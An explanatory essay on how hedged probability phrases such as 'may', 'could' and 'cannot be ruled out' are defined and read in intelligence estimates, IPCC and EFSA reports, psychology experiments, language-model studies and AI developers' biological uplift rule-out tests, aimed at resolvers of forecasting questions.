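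Even Kent's colleagues did not all use "possible" as he did. Interpreters of aerial photographs, for example, called a building a "possible" missile site when that explanation was reasonable and more likely than the others they had considered. Kent equated this with his own "probable". Military attachés graded the content of their reports from 1 to 5, with "possibly true" in the middle at 3, and used 6 for content they could not judge. Kent observed that in ordinary speech people often use "possible" for a low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%. According to the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts surveyed about such words most often gave "may" a 50% chance.

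The rule also depends on analysts using "possible" only when they can't estimate a probability. Kent thought that estimates were often difficult but rarely impossible, and that analysts facing a difficult one often looked for a phrase that would spare them the responsibility. A "may" in a published report therefore doesn't show by itself whether the writers had too little evidence or had enough and preferred not to commit themselves.

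### The 2007 estimate on Iran

Four decades later, US intelligence gave "may" a definition close to Kent's. After the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the National Intelligence Council began explaining its vocabulary in a box inside each estimate. The best-known example is its November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The council released the box with the main findings that December. The findings caused a political controversy because the first was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reports that senior intelligence officials were still repeating the main findings in early 2012.

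The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) explains that analysts use "might" or "may" when they cannot assess how likely something is, generally because information is missing, sketchy or fragmented. They use "we cannot rule out", "we cannot dismiss" and "we cannot discount" for an unlikely, improbable or remote event whose consequences make it worth mentioning. In the report, "unlikely" and "remote" mean a less than even chance.

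By these definitions, "cannot rule out" is more informative about probability than "may". An event that analysts "cannot rule out" has a probability below 50%, while one that "may" happen could have a probability of 2% or 90%. Suppose a forecasting question resolves Yes only if an authority considers an event more likely than not. The question should resolve No if the authority "cannot rule out" the event, but a statement that the event "may" happen isn't enough to determine whether the authority considers it more likely than not.

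The estimate itself provides a test of the second definition. One sentence begins, "We cannot rule out that Iran has acquired from abroad", and covers past and future acquisitions of either a complete weapon or enough fissile material to make one. The sentence before it states, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran had not obtained enough material for a weapon, and elsewhere the council states with the same confidence that Iran did not have a weapon. For past acquisitions, then, the rest of the text supports the definition, because the analysts plainly thought they were unlikely. The possibility was also serious enough to mention, since a purchase would have allowed Iran to skip years of enriching uranium.

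For a future purchase, the reader can rely only on the definition, because none of the published findings gives a likelihood that Iran would buy a weapon later. The sentence also has no end date. If the chance of a purchase were 3% in any one year, it would be 26%, or "unlikely", over the ten years that the estimate covered. Over 25 years it would be 53%, and the definition would no longer fit.

The surrounding text can also be hard to interpret. In the same passage, the analysts assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some fissile material. Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, asked how evidence that inspires so little confidence could make something probable, and complained that such wording mainly allowed officials to disregard the estimate.

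The council's use of "might" also fits its own definition. The analysts wrote that some combination of pressure and opportunities might prompt Iran to extend its halt, but that the combination was difficult to specify. They could hardly have assigned a probability to the effect of a policy they couldn't describe.

The box does not include "could", and a comparison published with the estimate shows how little a reader can learn about probability from the word. In 2005 the agencies wrote that Iran "could" produce enough fissile material for a weapon by the end of the decade if it made faster progress than it had so far. In 2007 they gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date for Iran to have enough highly enriched uranium, and called that date "very unlikely". They had new information by then, so their view in 2005 may have been different. But a reader of the 2005 sentence had no way to tell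 whether the analysts thought the chance was 10% or 60%.

These definitions applied to the council's own estimates. The current US directive includes neither, so a resolver can't assume that an American agency writing "cannot rule out" in 2027 means what the council meant in 2007.

### Sea level at the IPCC

The IPCC has used "cannot be ruled out" in almost the opposite way. Its sixth assessment applied the phrase to a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under very high greenhouse gas emissions. It cited "deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" as the reason, in a sentence quoted by the climate science website RealClimate. The IPCC's main projections for very high emissions are far lower, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 and 0.98 to 1.88 metres by 2150, according to ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*.

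*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains why the IPCC's higher sea-level figures have no likelihood term. Scientists have several ways to project how much ice will melt or slide into the sea. Some use established ice-sheet models, one allows for the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and another relies on structured expert judgment. These methods produce probability distributions that differ widely when emissions are high. Experts face deep uncertainty when they don't know which model or distribution is right, or can't agree on one. The IPCC therefore applied "likely" only to the central range from the methods in which it had medium confidence.

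In the IPCC's sentence about a 2-metre sea-level rise, "cannot be ruled out" means that the experts had no agreed probability to report, which is what the National Intelligence Council meant by "may". A resolver who applied the Council's definition of "cannot be ruled out" would conclude that the IPCC considered the rise unlikely, which the IPCC did not say.

The "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, doesn't give a reliable upper limit on the chance of a 2-metre rise. The arithmetic used for warming above 6°C would put that chance at 34% at most, but as Kopp and colleagues note, the range covers only the processes that the projections included. A rise of 2 metres would probably require rapid ice loss of a kind that those projections leave out.

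In its first three assessments, the IPCC did give a likelihood, calling a large contribution from Antarctica within a century "unlikely", of "low" likelihood and "very unlikely". According to Kopp and colleagues, these reports treated rapid ice loss as improbable, although some researchers had been more cautious. In 1982, for example, one team wrote that it was "not inconceivable" that continued warming could make the West Antarctic ice sheet break up quickly. A resolver who reads the newer phrase as "improbable" is restoring an estimate that the IPCC no longer makes.

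The IPCC's sentence also applies only to a world with very high emissions. A forecaster who puts the chance of such emissions at 20%, and the chance of a 2-metre rise in that case at 10%, should put the chance of both at 2%.

### Food safety's alternative

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, has adapted the IPCC's scale. Assessors who follow its rules would have little reason to write "may" or "cannot be ruled out". Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, tell assessors to print the probability band next to any likelihood term, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". Assessors who are very uncertain can start with the range from 0% to 100% and remove the parts they don't find credible. If they can't remove any, they should report the answer as "inconclusive", "cannot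 conclude" or "unknown". An assessor who wanted to write "may" in Kent's sense would therefore have to use one of these terms instead.

Under a similar rule in EFSA's companion document, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, assessors who can't give a number should state explicitly that the probability cannot be assessed. When an assessment is inconclusive, EFSA also advises its communicators to avoid wording that suggests there is more to say. In its example, the experts "could not reach a conclusion" on the risk to cattle, ducks and several other animals because they lacked data. "A risk to cattle cannot be excluded" would describe the same evidence, but some readers would think it meant a small risk and others would read it as a warning.

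Benford and colleagues add that when assessors leave a source of uncertainty out of their calculations, they must not call its effect "likely", "unlikely", "minor" or "negligible". Assessors who know enough to use such a word can include the effect in their probability, at least roughly. The same reasoning counts against "cannot rule out" as the National Intelligence Council defined it, because analysts who know that an event is unlikely could say "unlikely" and then explain why it matters.

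Sometimes the law or an official requires a flat answer, such as "safe". Benford and colleagues advise assessors and officials to agree how close to 0% or 100% a probability must be to count as practical certainty. If the assessors can't reach that level, they report that they cannot draw a conclusion. Without an agreed level, it is unclear what "cannot be ruled out" means. Suppose two institutes both think that a model has a 2% chance of providing serious uplift. An institute with a 5% threshold would rule uplift out, but one with a 0.1% threshold would write that it "cannot be ruled out". Their reports would appear to conflict even though their estimates are the same.

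### What linguistics and psychology add

Linguists call "may" and "might" epistemic modals when they describe what is possible given what somebody knows. On the standard account, "the model may provide uplift" is true if the speaker's evidence is compatible with at least one situation in which the model provides uplift. "It cannot be ruled out that the model provides uplift" means that the evidence doesn't exclude every such situation. The two phrases are therefore literally equivalent, and both mean only that the possibility remains open.

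Whether a sentence with "may" or "cannot be ruled out" is true depends on whose evidence counts. Before anyone has tested a new model, "it may provide uplift" is true for almost everyone. After a careful test, one institute might truthfully write that the model does not provide uplift. Another institute that hasn't seen the results can still truthfully write that it may. A resolver can't infer from these two statements alone that the experts disagree.

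Two possibilities also can't always be combined, as two facts can. Your keys may be in the kitchen and may be in the car, but they can't be in both. Likewise, if an institute writes that a model may help with designing a pathogen and may help with producing one, it hasn't claimed that the model may help with both. Resolving a question that requires help with both steps takes a statement about both together.

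Readers usually infer more than the literal meaning because they assume people make the strongest statement they can support. If an institute writes "may", a reader may conclude that it couldn't justify "likely". This would explain why, as Kent noticed, "possible" suggests a low probability in everyday use. But the inference fails when a lawyer has softened the sentence, or when the institute avoids likelihood terms in all its reports.

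Psychologists, including Karl Halvor Teigen and Marie Juanchich, have tested how people use these words. In some experiments, participants saw a range of outcomes, such as projections of global warming from different climate models, and completed a sentence about what "can" happen. They tended to choose the highest value in the range, however rare it was. But people who read such sentences tended to think the outcome had a substantial chance of happening. Listeners seem to interpret "can" as a statement about probability when speakers are using it to show how large an effect might be.

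The same thing could happen with a report on uplift. A writer could cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and accurately report that AI "could make novices 2.6 times as successful", although 2.6 is the top of the plausible range and the central estimate was 1.4. The bottom of the range would support the claim that AI "could reduce novices' success by a quarter".

### Telling the readings apart

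The table lists the main readings of each phrase, with the probabilities that each reading allows and the clues that support it.

| Phrase | Reading | Probability allowed | Clues in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, might | The experts can't estimate the chance | Anything between 0% and 100% | A definition like the one from 2007; a remark that data are missing |
| May, might | The chance is low | Above 0% but below roughly 20–40% | The writers call other events "likely" or "probable" |
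| Could, can | The ability exists | Near 100% for the ability; none given for its use | Test results; a description of a completed task |
| Could, can | The outcome is at the edge of a range | Usually low for the stated value | A specific figure; "up to"; a lower central estimate |
| Cannot be ruled out | The event is unlikely but serious | Above 0% but below 50% | A definition like the one from 2007; a nearby statement that the event is improbable |
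| Cannot be ruled out | The experts have no agreed probability | Anything above 0% | "Deep uncertainty"; models that disagree |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence doesn't meet a standard for excluding the event | Possibly any value above the level that counts as excluded | A stated standard; a rule-out test of the kind AI developers use |

The best clue to what a hedge means is a definition published by the authority, provided that the authority follows it. Such definitions may be hard to find. Hart and colleagues found that the 100 European opinions very rarely defined their terms. Without a definition, the best evidence is the neighbouring sentences. If an institute writes, "We think it improbable that the model helps novices, but uplift cannot be ruled out," its probability is below 50%. It gives no probability if it writes, "We had time to test only two of the five steps, and uplift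 cannot be ruled out."

Recommended safeguards are only limited evidence of how likely an institute considers uplift to be. An institute that advises a developer to restrict a model may believe that uplift is likely, but the same advice could make sense at a probability of 5% if the harm would be severe enough.

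## How far do readers agree on what the words mean?

A published definition of "likely" helps a resolver only if people use the word as defined. Researchers have tested this by asking people what probability a word means, or which word fits a given probability. People agree fairly well on "likely" and "almost certainly" but poorly on "possibly" and "could". Showing them an official scale helps less than its designers might hope.

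### Analysts and policy officers

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a Cold War survey of 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 officers on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten or marked it "not applicable". Wark found a consensus on 16 of the expressions, which he defined as at least 70% of answers falling within ten points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of people marking the expression "not applicable".

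Among the analysts, 99% put "almost certainly" within ten points of 90%, and 83% put "likely" within ten points of 70%. For "possibly", only 53% were within ten points of the most common answer, 50%. Agreement was even lower, at 49%, for "serious possibility", the phrase from the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia. Answers for that phrase had two peaks and ranged from about 25% to 95%.

"May" passed the test, with 73% of analysts within ten points of 50%, but this agreement could be misleading. When someone marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded only their average, so a person who thought "may" could mean anything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%, the same as someone who thought it meant an even chance. Some of the analysts who appeared to agree may have thought "may" didn't indicate any particular probability.

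The survey also included 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. Where Wark could compare an expression in a sentence with the same expression on its own, the most common answers were within ten points of each other. But in one sentence, respondents read that the North Koreans had shown respect for American power and that "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". They then estimated how probable this made further provocations against South Korea. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, and only 22% of the analysts were near the most common answer. Wark later called the question a non sequitur, because the sentence was about an attitude, not provocations. A resolver has the same problem when an institute assesses one event and the forecasting question is about another.

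Policy officers tended to give lower figures than the analysts who wrote for them. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. For "undoubtedly", it was 100% among analysts and 90% among policy officers. Wark ran the survey informally and couldn't rule out collusion within offices, so small differences are weak evidence.

A later test found less agreement. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes how 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, assigned percentages to a set of sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on the rest. The two results are closer than they look, because Wark's standard for consensus allowed up to 30% of people to fall outside a 20-point range, and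 such outliers are easy to see in a chart of 23 individual answers.

The same chapter describes an analyst who later replaced the hedges in one of his own articles with numbers. He had written that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week", and said he had meant a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article thought it meant about 80%, though both had believed they agreed.

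### Which words analysts choose

Wark's respondents turned words into numbers, but Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, had 26 analysts from one British intelligence organisation put probabilities into words. She showed them 11 circles, each with a different share of its area coloured black, from 0% to 100%, and they described the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black.

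The analysts produced 160 phrases, about ten each. Half used "likely", always for chances of 60% to 80%, which is close to the official British and American bands. More than half used "unlikely", for anything from 10% to 40%. Analysts used "possible" for every step from 10% to 60%. At least one wrote "more likely than not" for a circle that was 40% black, probably by mistake.

None of the 26 analysts used "realistic possibility", although the British Defence Intelligence scale at the time assigned it the range from 25% to 50%. They also didn't use "roughly even chance", the American directive's term for the middle of the range. They used "highly unlikely" for chances of 10% to 20%, while the Defence Intelligence scale put it below 10%. The Probability Yardstick puts the term at 10–20%, which matches how these analysts were already using it.

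Analysts may use words even more loosely in reports on subjects such as foreign weapons programmes, where the probabilities aren't known as they are for a spinner. The sample was also small. But Dhami cites a similar exercise in which Thomas Wallsten and colleagues collected 170 phrases from 119 CIA analysts, so the variety isn't limited to one British office.

### Readers who have the official scale

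In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues tested whether a scale helps readers (summarised in Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*). People read sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the lowest and highest probability the authors might have meant, and a best estimate. One group had no guidance, a second could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and a third saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)".

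Readers in the third group agreed most closely with the official scale. Compared with the other two groups, they gave narrower ranges, and their typical answers were less bunched around the middle. Budescu and colleagues later found the same advantage in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, and another team found it with the US intelligence scale.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues used some of the international data to examine whether the scale itself was at fault (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2015). Even though readers could consult the IPCC's table, only 27% of best estimates in Britain and 25% in Australia fell within the official ranges.

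Ho and colleagues then built two alternative scales from the answers of about 340 American readers. For one, they plotted everyone's best estimates for each term and put the boundary between two terms where the two curves crossed. For the other, they estimated how well each probability fitted each term and assigned it to the term it fitted best.

| Term | IPCC band | From best estimates | From degree of fit |
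|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The second method's bands contained 50% of the British answers and 45% of the Australian ones, nearly twice as many as the IPCC's. Part of the gain comes from wider bands, since a band of 75–100% for "very likely" captures more answers than one of 90–100%. The band for "likely" starts as low as 40% because the scale had only four terms, so one of them had to cover the middle.

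Even so, about half of the answers fell outside bands designed around ordinary usage. Readers disagreed with one another as well as with the IPCC, so moving the bands' boundaries could solve only part of the problem.

In a second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, could replace each of eight phrases. Ho and colleagues built scales from these ratings and tested them on 27 British analysts. The scale based on degree of fit matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the UK Defence Intelligence scale. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the US scale than to the UK one.

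The analysts' readings differed most from the official bands at the ends of the scale. On average, the Canadian analysts thought 84% best fit "almost certainly", which the US scale defines as 95–99%. They placed "very likely" at 83%, so the two terms meant nearly the same thing to them. "Remote chance" averaged 23%, far above the US limit of 5%.

Mandel and Irwin ran a larger experiment with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Everyone saw a version of NATO's five-step scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read a fictional intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. It said either that half were likely (or unlikely) to survive, or that half were likely (or unlikely) to die. Some people saw only the word, some the word with its percentage range, and some only the numbers.

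| Format | Best estimate inside the NATO band |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and numbers | 69% |
| Numbers only | 69% |

Among people who saw only the word, the typical answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at or near 50%. They had seen the scale moments earlier and could click a button to see it again, but only about half did. Those who looked again did better, though still worse than people who had the numbers in the sentence. Some people in the word-only group had seen a scale that listed the terms in order without numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people whose scale had numbers, so showing the numerical ranges on an earlier page helped little.

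Adding the word to the numbers didn't help either. Of the people who had just read "60% - 90% chance", or the equivalent for "unlikely", 31% still gave a best estimate outside the range. The wording may have contributed to this. The sentence was about *half* of the civilians, and some people may have answered 50% because they confused the share who would die with the chance of that happening. The participants were also members of a paid online panel, and a resolver would probably be more careful.

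Even IPCC authors don't always interpret probability phrases as the IPCC's scale defines them, according to a survey by Kause and colleagues. The survey presented four phrases, first alone and then in a sentence from an IPCC report, which gave each author eight chances to match the scale. Of the 111 authors who named a single discipline, 29% never matched it, compared with 8% of the 39 who named several.

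### The pull towards the middle

In most of these experiments, readers shift the probabilities of terms towards 50%, lowering those for "very likely" and "almost certainly" and raising those for "very unlikely" and "remote chance". This pattern could have several causes.

Some people answer 50% when they mean "I don't know". In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 37% of those who saw only a word gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word with numbers. About one in ten of the word-only group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates. These people weren't noticeably worse with numbers than the rest of the group, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that they don't translate such words into probabilities. Removing everyone who answered about 50% brought the typical readings of "likely" and "unlikely" back inside their bands, but people who saw only numbers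 still gave more extreme answers than those who saw only words.

Averages also exaggerate the effect. A reader who misunderstands "almost certainly" has little room to answer too high, so nearly all mistakes lower the average. The Canadian analysts' average of 84% may therefore reflect a few very low answers more than a shared belief that the term means 84%.

If a question resolves Yes above 50%, reading a phrase as closer to 50% than its definition hardly matters, as long as the reader stays on the same side of 50%. It matters a great deal at a threshold such as 90%. The IPCC's "very likely" meets that threshold by definition, but a resolver who intuitively read it as 80% would choose No.

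### Severe and unusual events

Readers also interpret a term differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty in words, describes three sets of experiments between 1990 and 2011. In these experiments, people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe, even after controlling for how common the events were. Dhami cites a related result in which analysts and students gave terms higher numbers when the terms described the failure of a military operation than when they described its success.

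One possible reason is that people expect experts to soften bad news. A patient who hears that a serious complication is "possible" may suspect the doctor thinks it is probable.

Mandel and Irwin found that changing the description from lives saved ("half will survive") to lives lost ("half will die") made no detectable difference in their task. Because both sentences describe the same outcome, with the same consequences, this result doesn't count against the severity effect.

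People also read a higher probability into an expression when it describes a common event, such as rain in a wet month, than when it describes a rare one. A finding that a model is "likely" to help someone build a biological weapon concerns an event that is both severe and rare, so its severity would raise the probability readers infer while its rarity would lower it. None of the experiments tested such a case, and a resolver can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

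Readers also disagree because of their existing beliefs. Ho and colleagues note that readers interpreted IPCC statements differently depending on their politics and attitudes towards the environment. Strong views about AI risk could easily affect how resolvers interpret an institute's "may".

### Language models as readers

A language model may also resolve these questions, so it matters whether models interpret the words as people do. Researchers first compared models' interpretations with people's in detail in 2024, using models that are now long out of date.

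In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They put the same questions to ten models. The sentences combined 14 expressions of uncertainty with statements that nobody could check. Each answer's score was the share of people who had given the same answer, to the nearest five percentage points.

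| Reader | Average share of people giving the same answer |
|---|---|
| Always the most common human answer | 27.6% |
| Gemini | 25.4% |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% |
| An individual person | 17.6% |

Seven of the ten models matched the population better than a typical person did. The models tended to repeat the most common answer while people's answers varied, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Ten copies of one model could therefore give the same reading even if a large minority of people would reject it, and their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence that the reading was right.

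The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the test with simple facts and falsehoods, such as a correct or incorrect capital city. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But six of the better models gave answers that averaged 7 points higher for true statements than for false ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. ChatGPT did something similar when it wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans drive climate change, but described only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

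The second headline is arguably better journalism, but a resolver has to report what the authority judged. A model whose prior is that AI already helps novices build weapons might interpret "uplift is possible" as a near-certain finding, while one with a sceptical prior might interpret it as close to a denial.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found less favourable results for two older models. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from a survey of 123 people on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4 on 12. Many of the gaps were modest, however. GPT-4's typical answer differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "probable", and was identical for "almost certain" and "about even". Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made little difference to most terms, but it moved "we doubt" by 40 points for GPT-4 and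 65 for GPT-3.5.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) covers newer systems. The researchers gave 11 expressions to 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked each model ten times for a number. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and almost always agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher probabilities than people for the other terms, including "unlikely" and "improbable". "Possible" varied most. The models averaged about 51% and people about 37%, but the human average is a poor summary because people's answers cluster near zero and near 50%.

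Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent but increased the differences between models. The word "possible" was an exception for several advanced models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whose answers varied more when they had to give reasons. They may have been weighing different meanings of the word each time. That would be sensible, but a resolver that does this can reach different decisions on the same sentence.

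Some small models made stranger errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90%. Another small model put "almost certain" at 1% because it had started estimating how likely the prompt's wording was.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50% would produce an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse. A strong model is therefore fairly consistent when it reads isolated words. But the researchers didn't use the words in statements, so their results can't show whether newer models still mix their own beliefs into their readings.

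### What resolvers can be expected to read alike

The table compares three of the studies of analysts. Wark's columns give the analysts' most common answer and the share of answers within ten points of it. Ho and colleagues' figures are the average probabilities that Canadian and British analysts thought best fit each term. Dhami's figures are the probabilities that analysts used each term to describe.

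| Term | Wark: common answer | Wark: agreement | Ho and colleagues | Dhami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 90% | 99% | 84%, 89% | 90% |
| Very likely | not tested | not tested | 83%, 83% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | 69%, 74% | 60–80% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 31%, 28% | 10–40% |
| Possible, possibly | 50% | 53% | not tested | 10–60% |

Professional readers can be expected to put "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain" above 50% and "unlikely" below it, so they should usually agree, without a scale, on whether an authority using these terms considers an event more likely than not. They can't be expected to separate "very likely" from "almost certain", or to agree on whether "unlikely" means 15% or 35%. Questions with thresholds such as 20% or 90% therefore need a published probability range for each term.

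Agreement on "possible", "could" and "might" is too weak for either purpose. If we drew two resolvers at random from Wark's analysts, the chance that both would be within ten points of the common answer would be 69% (0.83²) for "likely" but 28% (0.53²) for "possibly".

It is less clear whether readers disagree more about the meaning of negative terms than positive ones. Dhami advises against "unlikely", citing a 2012 experiment as evidence that readers vary more in how they interpret negative wording. Kause and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite claim.

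Readers with a scale at hand often ignored it, while those who saw numbers beside the word did much better, so printing a scale somewhere in the question isn't enough. Question writers can put "likely (55–80%)" wherever the term appears, so that forecasters and the resolver see the same meaning. The rules should also require the resolver to apply the band instead of a personal sense of the word. A resolver with clear rules would probably do better than the participants in these experiments, who had to guess what a writer meant, which is harder than looking up a term and following an instruction.

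Such rules can make resolvers consistent, but they can't make the authority's staff follow the scale when writing. If an analyst uses "unlikely" for a 10% chance, resolvers may all convert it to 20–45% and be wrong about what the analyst believed. A scale also can't help with a word it leaves out, such as "possible", the word readers agree on least.

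## What do AI assessors mean when they cannot rule out uplift?

When an AI developer writes that it "cannot rule out" uplift, it usually means that it tried and failed to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Under the developer's own rules, that failure is enough to trigger stronger safeguards. The phrase explains the decision to add those safeguards, but it doesn't mean that the developer thinks uplift is improbable.

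### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer begins with a capability threshold, a written description of the ability that would call for stronger safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

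Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because someone would have to build one. Instead, they choose tasks the model would need to do well to give that help, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, and set a threshold score. If the model scores below it, the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability and can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the model scores above it, the developer can run a more realistic test, perhaps with human participants, or apply stronger safeguards without settling the question.

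A low score is more informative than a high one because the tests measure knowledge that is necessary for providing uplift but far from sufficient.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% estimate that its new model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would score above the line 95% of the time, and a model without it would do so half the time. A low score would cut the developer's estimate to about 2%, while a high score would raise it only to 32%. If the developer needs a probability below 5% to rule the capability out, it can do so after a low score. After a high score, it must write that it cannot rule the capability out, even though it still thinks there is about a 68% chance that the model doesn't have it.

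An easy test gives even less information. If models without the capability also score above the line 95% of the time, a high score leaves the estimate at 20%, where it started. The developer still can't rule the capability out, but the score is no evidence that the model has it.

If two assessors rule out uplift only when they put its probability below 5%, one who puts it at 6% and one who puts it at 90% would both write that they "cannot rule out" uplift. A reader applying the National Intelligence Council's 2007 definition of the phrase would take both estimates to be below even odds, which is wrong for the second. The reader can infer only that the probability is at least 5%, and can't infer even that unless the assessor has published the threshold.

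The probability that a model could help an attacker is different from the probability that someone will use it in an attack. An assessor might be 90% sure that a model gives novices uplift and still think an attack very unlikely, because few people would try and most of them would fail for other reasons.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as a precaution. Because the model had done better on the company's tests, Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would give uplift to people with basic science backgrounds.

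"No longer" implies that Anthropic had been able to rule out this uplift for earlier models, so its estimate had probably risen past whatever standard it was using. But Anthropic gave no figure for that standard, and "confidently" could mean 90% or 99.9%.

The evidence included a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps of the process. The participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

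Even so, the result was well short of Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic set this threshold at five times the performance of the trial's internet group, which scored 25%. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53, which implies a score of about 63%. That gain was still too large for the company to treat the model as safe.

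Ho and Berg also found the fivefold threshold hard to interpret. Five times 25% is 125%, which no one could reach if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. It had not published the grading rubric either, so outsiders couldn't judge what a score of 63% meant.

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people following basic biology protocols, and saw no evidence of uplift. A study of eight people can easily miss a large effect. Everyone also did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which left little room for an AI model to improve results. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

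Other developers made similar decisions that summer. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for weapons uplift, which the company sets below the dangerous capability itself. Both developers took precautions before establishing that their systems had the dangerous capability.

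### What the tests leave open

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Many of the tests were benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Models had already reached or passed expert scores on most published benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought poor results on such tests would be reassuring but good results were highly ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the real work. In one benchmark, for example, models must find errors that its designers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

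Ho and Berg took the Virology Capabilities Test more seriously. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many depend on experience that scientists rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg thought a model that beat the experts might well help an amateur, but they were reluctant to infer uplift from questions and answers alone.

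Sceptics have two objections that such tests don't fully address. Laboratory work requires physical skills that people learn by doing, and making a virus requires equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some merit, but that neither was strong enough to dismiss the risk. Experts don't single out physical skill as the main obstacle, and many people already have access to laboratories.

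They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its protections, since the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. These conclusions are compatible because an assessor needs much less evidence to justify a precaution than to establish that a model provides uplift.

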